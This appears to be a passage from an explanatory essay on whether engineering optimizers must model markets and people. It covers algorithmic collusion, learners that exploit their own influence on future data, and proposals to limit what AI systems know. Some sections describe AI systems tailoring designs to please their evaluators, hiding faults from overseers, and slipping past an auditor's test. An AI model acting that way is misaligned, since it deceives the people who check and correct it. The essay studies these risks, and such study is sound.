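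In another variation, the researchers told agents with the undercutting prompt that profit sooner is always preferable to profit later, which should make a future price war less of a deterrent. Surprisingly, the average price barely changed, at 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. This is only weak evidence that they don't calculate the value of future profits, because the instruction didn't specify how much less a later profit was worth, and a slight preference for early profit would not change the best strategy.

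### Traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into a version of Kyle's market with several informed traders instead of one. The traders meet repeatedly, and the market also includes a group of investors who buy less as the price rises, whatever the asset is worth. Each program chooses its order using only the last period's price and asset value.

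The earlier numerical example of Kyle's model shows what the traders could gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them know that an asset is worth 10 more than people expect, and each share bought raises the price by 0.005. (In the full model, the market maker would adjust this figure to the traders' behaviour.)

| Orders | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 667 shares, each order being the best reply to the other | 2,222 | 2,222 |
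| Both buy 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| The first buys 750, the second 500 | 2,812 | 1,875 |

The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would and earned more as a result. Why they learned this depended on the market.

When there are few noise traders and the price-sensitive investors don't respond strongly to price, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. They cannot see one another's orders, but an unusually large price move suggests that one of them has traded too much, and they all then trade aggressively for a while. The prospect of losing profit this way deters each program from trading too much. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders could also sustain this strategy, but only if noise is low enough for the price to reveal cheating.

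In noisier markets the programs place smaller orders because of a flaw in how they learn. If the noise traders' net order moves the price by 5 in the wrong direction, a trader who bought 750 shares loses 3,750 and one who bought 500 loses 2,500. On average, buying 750 is better by only 312. A program that tries 750 and has bad luck estimates a low value for that order and stops placing it, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck doesn't distort the estimate for long, because the program keeps placing the order and the average comes back down. Large orders have the most variable results, so the programs drop them most often, and if all the programs make this mistake, they all earn more.

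Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, labels these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

Changing the amount of noise can show whether a group of programs colludes through price triggers or through biased learning, which profits alone cannot show. Less noise strengthens collusion by price trigger and weakens collusion from biased learning. Making the programs more patient also strengthens the price trigger but hardly affects the bias. These comparisons distinguish a habit that fits the other traders' reactions from a learning error that resembles one.

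The algorithms in these experiments don't forecast or model the other traders' reasoning. They are what Dou and colleagues call model-free, meaning that they store the value of actions and no description of the market. In the table above, a trader who buys 500 because of the learning error has a design loss of 312 and is still better off than under competition. So an optimizer's high profit is poor evidence that it has learned how the market responds.

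All the programs in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that nobody would want to upgrade, because the others would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems doubtful, because the first to upgrade would collect the extra profit until the others caught up, and no trader can commit to not upgrading.

The same slides by Goldstein describe a follow-up in which the programs plan ahead instead of only reacting. They learned to buy together until the price formed a bubble and then to sell together, which caused a crash-like reversal. Planning a price path presumably requires some forecast of how the price will respond, but no knowledge of the other traders beyond how their orders affect the price.

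### One function in place of the market

A battery operator can work with much less. In *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that the operator cannot see the combined costs of all the other generators, and so cannot compute how the market would clear. They replace those costs with a sensitivity function f:

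price with the battery = price without it − f(power sold − power bought)

The function f(x) is zero when the battery is idle and increases with the power x it sells. Suppose f(x) is 0.05x, the price without the battery would be $60, and the operator expects to sell the stored energy for $50 later. Selling x megawatts for an hour earns (60 − 0.05x − 50)·x dollars more than waiting. The operator does best by selling 100 MW, which lowers the price to $55 and gains $500, whereas a price taker would sell all its stored energy.

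This function, f, is a forecast in the sense used above, and it is the optimizer's only information about the rest of the market. It reflects rivals' reactions to the extent that they affected the data behind it. It does not represent rivals individually, so the method could not detect that one generator had changed its strategy.

Yi and colleagues train a neural network that predicts prices from past prices and demand. An optimization problem turns its predictions into the battery's bids, which a simulated market then accepts or rejects. The training aims to bring the battery's final charging and discharging close to the best possible, rather than to make the price predictions as accurate as possible. This suits a battery, because an accurate average price is of little use to it. In tests with New York market data, the method earned more than the alternatives they tested.

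It has two limitations for a large battery. First, the paper defines its training targets as the decisions that would have been best at historical prices. These are a price taker's decisions, so training pulls the network towards selling too much at the peaks. Second, the same f is used for every hour. In the small grid described earlier, 100 MW from a battery would leave the price at $30 in the ordinary hour, because the gas plant would still be needed. In the peak hour, the same 100 MW would displace the peaking plant and lower the price from $100 to $30, so a function fitted to both hours would be wrong in each.

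### When a short-sighted learner exploits its own influence

An engineer might try to avoid all this by having the optimizer treat prices as fixed and count only the current period's profit. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such learners keep behaving this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such changes hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

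One test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In every round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time and earn −1/2 per round, although it would earn 0 by always cooperating. A learner that cooperates has exploited its influence on its own future rewards, which its designers did not intend.

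Plain learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. The rewards were the same and each learner was as short-sighted as before, but learners that happened to cooperate earned more over several rounds, so the training kept and copied them. This unintended cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. In a second test, on a prediction problem, some learners gave bad answers to one question because that made the next one easier.

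The same thing could happen in the alloy project. Suppose the smelters set each year's price according to last year's order. An optimizer that re-reads the price each year again settles at 53.3 tonnes, with a surplus of 1,422. The company then runs twenty copies in separate regional markets, each with slightly different settings, and keeps the most profitable ones. One copy has a faulty setting that values the first tonne at 80 instead of 100. It orders less, so its price falls, and it settles at 40 tonnes with a surplus of 1,600. The company therefore keeps it. After a few rounds of selection, the company has an optimizer that buys like a monopsonist, although prices are still fixed in its formula.

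Krueger and colleagues call their remedy context swapping. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's restraint goes to whichever learner comes next. In the alloy example, the faulty copy would order too little each year and leave the low price to another copy, so it would rank below the others. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners, but with small populations and very frequent replacement, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

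Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site whose recommendations change what readers like and which readers come back. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, partly by making the audience easier to predict. Readers' interests and the mix of readers both shifted more than under plain training at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

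A short-sighted learner can fail even without an outer selection loop. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so its data come mostly from cooperating after cooperation (reward 0) and defecting after defection (reward −1/2). The averages can then make cooperation look as good as defection. The agent does not forecast its effect on the next round or optimize for it.

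These tests can detect whether a learner exploits its influence, but not whether it represents that influence. In the population-based runs, the knowledge is encoded in which copies survived, and an engineer who read a surviving copy's code would find nothing about future rewards. The debate over keeping such systems ignorant of markets includes whether limiting what an optimizer learns to exploit could serve as a safety measure.

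### Project Nessie

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so the best-known account of a deployed system that exploited rivals' reactions comes from a lawsuit. In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states filed an antitrust suit against Amazon. Part of the suit concerns an algorithm called Project Nessie. Most of the detail about it comes from a less redacted version of the complaint released that November.

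According to the FTC, Amazon's Nessie algorithm predicted which products other online stores would raise prices on if Amazon did so first. Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high when the other stores matched them. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also alleges that Amazon turned the algorithm off when it expected more public attention, such as during the holiday season, and that in 2022 an executive suggested bringing it back.

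Amazon disputes this. Its spokesman said Nessie was meant to keep the company's automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped years ago.

If the FTC's description is right, people built Nessie to forecast, product by product, how rivals would react. The Q-learning programs developed their forecasts as a habit, without being instructed to. Such a forecast doesn't need a model of how rivals think. Many online stores match Amazon's prices automatically, so a record of which ones followed earlier increases would supply much of the forecast.

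US law against price fixing applies only when there is an agreement, and the FTC does not claim that Amazon had one with the stores that followed its prices. The FTC is instead challenging Nessie as an unfair method of competition. In 2024 the judge, John Chun, let the FTC's claims go ahead but dismissed some of the states' claims. He later scheduled the trial for February 2027, so neither account of what Nessie did has been tested in court.

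## Arguments over keeping a large design optimizer ignorant of markets

Some researchers would limit very capable AI systems to technical knowledge so that the systems can't predict people well enough to deceive or exploit them.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, set out the case for building AI systems without "human models", meaning models of what people want, approve of or would do. Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers run it on made-up cities and judge whether the designs look good. If the system knows nothing about its judges, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has a model of the judges, it can tailor the design to please them even if that makes it worse for the city, so the engineers' check is less reliable. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

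They also worry about bugs. A faulty system that understands psychology can work out which mistakes its overseers will make and how to hide from them. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's goal, it would be better for that goal to concern puzzles than human preferences. They present these arguments as not decisive and ran no experiments.

STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. The model could still produce other models that do reason about people, and it would not help with research on making AI systems share human aims. Its work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains, but gains of that size usually require materials, factories and energy in quantities that move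 prices.

More recent proposals restrict knowledge less strictly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists narrow, specialized knowledge as one way to make AI agents less dangerous. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, each with a theory that people can use to check it. Even this system needs a model of the world, because a device's safety depends on its surroundings. It also needs enough common ground with its user to discuss what the device is for.

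### Whether developers can build ignorance in

Recent experiments suggest that developers can keep a particular subject out of a language model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data. Filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) weakened medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered model performed on medicine roughly like one trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied a similar filter to documents related to biological weapons, which, according to its subtitle, builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models.

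Neither tested removing information about markets, which would probably be harder. Medical text has a recognizable vocabulary, but prices and suppliers appear throughout engineering writing, for instance wherever an author explains why a cable is made of aluminium. Removing everything about people would leave very little text. A developer who wanted a system as ignorant as STEM AI would have to train it mostly on something other than text, such as simulations, formulas and measurements.

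Filtering market knowledge out of training suits a design optimizer well because its score comes from a formula, whereas a chatbot is trained partly on people's ratings of its answers and so learns about the people who rate it. But filtering affects only what a system knows when training ends. An optimizer that buys alloy can still learn from its own accounts how the price changes with the size of its orders.

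### The objection in four steps

The case against an ignorant optimizer can be put as an argument:

1. Capable design at scale moves prices.
2. An optimizer whose choices move prices has to know how the market responds in order to choose well.
3. The market's response comes from people.
4. Therefore the optimizer has to model people.

Whether a design moves prices depends more on its scale than on how capable the optimizer is. A mediocre plan for a continent's power lines can move prices, while a brilliant enzyme that needs a few kilograms of material a year does not. But small projects can still move prices together if many firms use the same optimizer. Suppose a hundred firms each have an alloy project one hundredth the size of the original. Each optimizer reads a price of 20 and orders 0.8 tonnes, which by itself would raise the price by 0.4. Together they order 80 tonnes, the price rises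 to 60, and all hundred projects earn nothing.

Knowing the market's response matters less than it seems. Anticipating rivals' prices barely improved profit in Shiau and Michalek's product studies, and the steam plant came out the same size whether or not the optimizer accounted for the response. But in the alloy project, an optimizer that reads the price only once loses the whole surplus. Setting a budget requires knowing the response more often than choosing a design does, so a bank that lends money for a project may need a market model even if the designer doesn't.

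People's decisions cause only part of the market's response, since building times and geology also limit supply. But other buyers choose whether to cut back or hoard, and the memory shortage showed how much that choice matters to a large buyer.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the three premises are true. Drivers' decisions determine the load on a bridge, but its designer can work from a weight in tonnes without a theory of why people drive. The two numbers in the alloy buyer's curve, at three digits each, hold at most about 20 bits of information, far too little for a model of anyone's psychology. Some test evidence supports this. In the Tokyo data, scrambling the traders' identities left average impact unchanged, and the surrogate models in the power plant studies worked without representing any particular rival.

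The premises do support the claim that someone has to study the market when the orders are large enough, but a person or another program can do this. The optimizer needs a model of particular people only if its job includes dealing with them, for example by negotiating with the only smelter or by trading after rivals have recognized it.

Buyers' tastes are part of the objective for consumer products, so an optimizer for cordless drills has to be told what people will pay for a larger battery. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the task of designing their transit system is hard even to specify without modelling people, because its passengers are human. Confinement is more practical for magnets and battery cathodes, whose customers can state their requirements as numbers.

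### Five ways to keep the optimizer ignorant

Applied to the alloy project, where the best order for the project is 40 tonnes, five workarounds give these results:

| Workaround | Alloy bought | Surplus | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the price rise at 5 percent | 2 tonnes | 156 | Argument only |
| Hand over a response curve | 40 tonnes | 1,600 | Simulated electricity markets |
| Re-read the price each year | 53.3 tonnes | 1,422 | A theorem about when orders settle |
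| Add a substitute at a fixed price of 45, and hand over the curve | 25 tonnes, plus 30 of the substitute | 1,825 | Argument only |
| Remove the gain from moving the price | 53.3 tonnes | 1,422 | Success in toy problems, failure in a simulated news site |

One option is to cap the order by limiting how much it can raise the price. With a starting price of 20, a 5 percent limit allows a rise of 1, which the order reaches at 2 tonnes, and the project gives up 90 percent of its possible surplus. A 25 percent limit would allow 10 tonnes and a surplus of 700. If the supply slope were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the 5 percent limit would allow 200 tonnes, more than the project could use. A cap therefore sacrifices almost no surplus in a deep market but nearly all of it in a shallow one, where the optimizer's ignorance matters.

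Setting a limit in tonnes also requires someone to know how much each tonne bought raises the price, whereas a limit on the live price doesn't, provided the firm buys in small pieces and can stop. Either limit has to cover every copy of the optimizer, since twenty copies that each buy 2 tonnes from the same smelters would double the price.

A person or a separate program can estimate how the price responds to orders and give the optimizer that response curve as part of its formula. The estimate can be fairly crude. If the true slope is 0.5, the optimizer earns 1,422 whether it receives 0.25 and orders 53.3 tonnes or receives 1 and orders 26.7 tonnes. Either error, a factor of two, reduces the surplus by 11 percent. The budget forecast can be further off, because with a slope of 0.25 the optimizer forecasts a surplus of 2,133, which is 50 percent more than it earns.

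Whoever estimates the curve still has to model people. If that is another AI system, the developers have two systems to check, although the one that understands the market neither designs nor buys anything. The developers would also need to limit which curves the optimizer can request, because an optimizer that can get a new curve for any situation, such as a smelter closing or a rival doubling its order, can piece together much of the market model it was supposed to lack. If it can't request new curves, someone else has to notice when the current one is out of date.

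The steam power plant and refinery studies tested this division of labour only with simulated prices. The curve helped the refinery, but the power plant's surrogate did no better than fixed prices.

The optimizer can re-read the price after each order, with the project accepting the loss from not predicting how its orders affect the price. This can suit repeated orders but not a single large purchase, because the project sees the effect only after ordering. The optimizer also has to be kept from using its own purchase records, or it will learn the effect from them. This is an odd restriction for engineering software, because users normally want it to learn from its mistakes.

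**Design in a substitute.** Suppose a second material works as well as the alloy and its market is deep enough for the price to stay at 45. An optimizer with the curve buys alloy until one more tonne adds 45 to the bill:

- 20 + Q = 45, so Q = 25 and the alloy's price is 32.5.
- It buys material of either kind until another tonne is worth 45, which happens at 55 tonnes. The other 30 tonnes are the substitute.
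- The gain is 3,987.5, the alloy costs 812.5 and the substitute costs 1,350, leaving 1,825.

A substitute also reduces how much the project loses by not knowing the market. If the project uses 55 tonnes in total, any amount of alloy from 0 to 50 tonnes earns at least 1,512.5, so an engineer could guess the split. With the 5 percent cap, the project would buy 2 tonnes of alloy and 53 of the substitute and earn 1,560, ten times what it could earn under the cap without the substitute.

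Re-reading prices works badly, however, when a substitute is available. In year 1 the optimizer reads an alloy price of 20, buys 80 tonnes and earns nothing. In year 2 it reads a price of 60, buys only the substitute and earns 1,512.5. The alloy price then falls back to 20, and the optimizer returns to alloy in year 3. Its surplus averages about 756 a year, whereas without the substitute its orders would have settled at a surplus of 1,422 a year.

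Real substitutes cost money before anyone buys them, because engineers have to test two versions of the part. Their prices may also rise, because other buyers will switch to the same substitutes if the alloy becomes expensive for everybody.

The last workaround lets the system know how the market responds but removes its gain from moving the price. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this idea by dividing the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part, then removing any incentive for the agent to control the delicate part. Delicate states are easy to influence badly, and it is hard to say what we want them to be. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs.

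If the price of alloy counts as delicate, the optimizer can use the curve to forecast the price, but it has to value each extra tonne as if buying it left the price unchanged. It then solves two equations together:

100 − Q = p and p = 20 + 0.5Q

The method orders 53.3 tonnes at a price of 46.7. An optimizer that re-reads prices would end up at the same quantity and price, but this method gets there on the first order, with an accurate budget and no cycling. The project still earns 178 less than it could. The method also assumes that side effects on the delicate part are harmless as long as the agent isn't aiming for them. That is doubtful in a shortage like the one in memory chips, where an order can set off panic buying whatever its purpose.

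Leaving an incentive out of a formula does not remove it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve results, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. The alloy buyer's incentive to order less is present whenever the price responds to its orders. Leaving the curve out hides this incentive, but keeping only the most profitable copies of the optimizer can reveal it again, as population-based training did in their tests. Their remedy, context swapping, worked only in the toy problems.

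### A predictor with nothing to gain

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Kumar and Garrabrant. Its proposed system, the Predictor, would model people fully, including their plans and deceptions, and would forecast the effects of its own answers. The Predictor's safety is supposed to come from how developers train it.

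The training data would label statements from ordinary sources as claims. If a smelter wrote that it was short of cash, the data would record only that the smelter wrote this, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that it was true. Training would reward only agreement with the fixed data and a prior (the probabilities assumed beforehand). It would never reward an answer for what happened after its release, and developers could not choose the next version by how well the last one's answers turned out. A Predictor trained this way would have no reason to forecast a high metal price in order to bring one about.

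Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the system's safety filter, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in training favours them. The argument is a formal one about a design, and they have not yet specified a complete method for labelling the data. A rule against choosing versions by their results would also be hard to keep in a company, where people naturally drop software that loses money.

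As the paper acknowledges, the guarantee covers the Predictor but not an agent that uses it, such as a design optimizer. Suppose the optimizer asks what alloy will cost if the project orders 30, 40 or 50 tonnes, and the Predictor's honest answers are 35, 40 and 45. The optimizer calculates surpluses of 1,500, 1,600 and 1,500 and orders 40 tonnes, so it uses its influence on the price even though the Predictor has no incentive to do so.

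### Market power from two numbers

An order of 40 tonnes is best for the project but bad for the smelters. If making Q tonnes costs them 20Q + Q²/4, as in the earlier bargaining example, the gains are:

| | Buying as a price taker | Buying with the response curve |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes | 53.3 | 40 |
| Price | 46.7 | 40 |
| Project's surplus | 1,422 | 1,600 |
| Smelters' profit | 711 | 400 |
| Total | 2,133 | 2,000 |

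The smelters lose 311 and the project gains 178. The difference of 133 is lost because the project doesn't buy some alloy that is worth more to it than it costs to make. The optimizer needs only the numbers 20 and 0.5 to do this. It deceives nobody and has no model of a person, so an inspector looking for human models would find nothing wrong.

Buying less to keep prices down is ordinary business behaviour, and textbooks teach the monopsony rule. But an optimizer can do it without anyone at the company choosing it, and it can change the design as well as the quantity. Each extra worker cost Syncrude $160,000, though the wage was $60,000, so an optimizer given that wage curve would replace one of them with a machine that cost $150,000 a year, and to an engineer this would look like a preference for automation.

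In simulations, programs have withheld supply when doing so was profitable. The program that set the wind farm's offers earned more by selling less power, though it had no information about any particular rival. The evidence from simulated markets is fairly direct, but the case over Nessie, the nearest real example, has not gone to trial.

An optimizer that knows its own price impact can reduce its suppliers' profits without any manipulation or deception, which is one reason to keep it ignorant of that impact. With the substitute at 45, a price taker would buy 50 tonnes of alloy and leave the smelters a profit of 625. An optimizer that knows the supply curve buys 25 tonnes and leaves them 156. Re-reading the price, or removing the gain from moving it, protects the smelters but costs the project 178.

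An auditor could test whether the optimizer is holding back by comparing the value of the last tonne with its price. At 40 tonnes the last tonne is worth 60 and costs 40, so a price taker would buy more, up to 53.3 tonnes, where both figures are 46.7. But the auditor needs a valuation that doesn't come from the optimizer. The faulty copy that values the first tonne at 80 instead of 100 also orders 40 tonnes. By its own formula the last tonne is worth 40, the same as the price, so the copy would pass the test.
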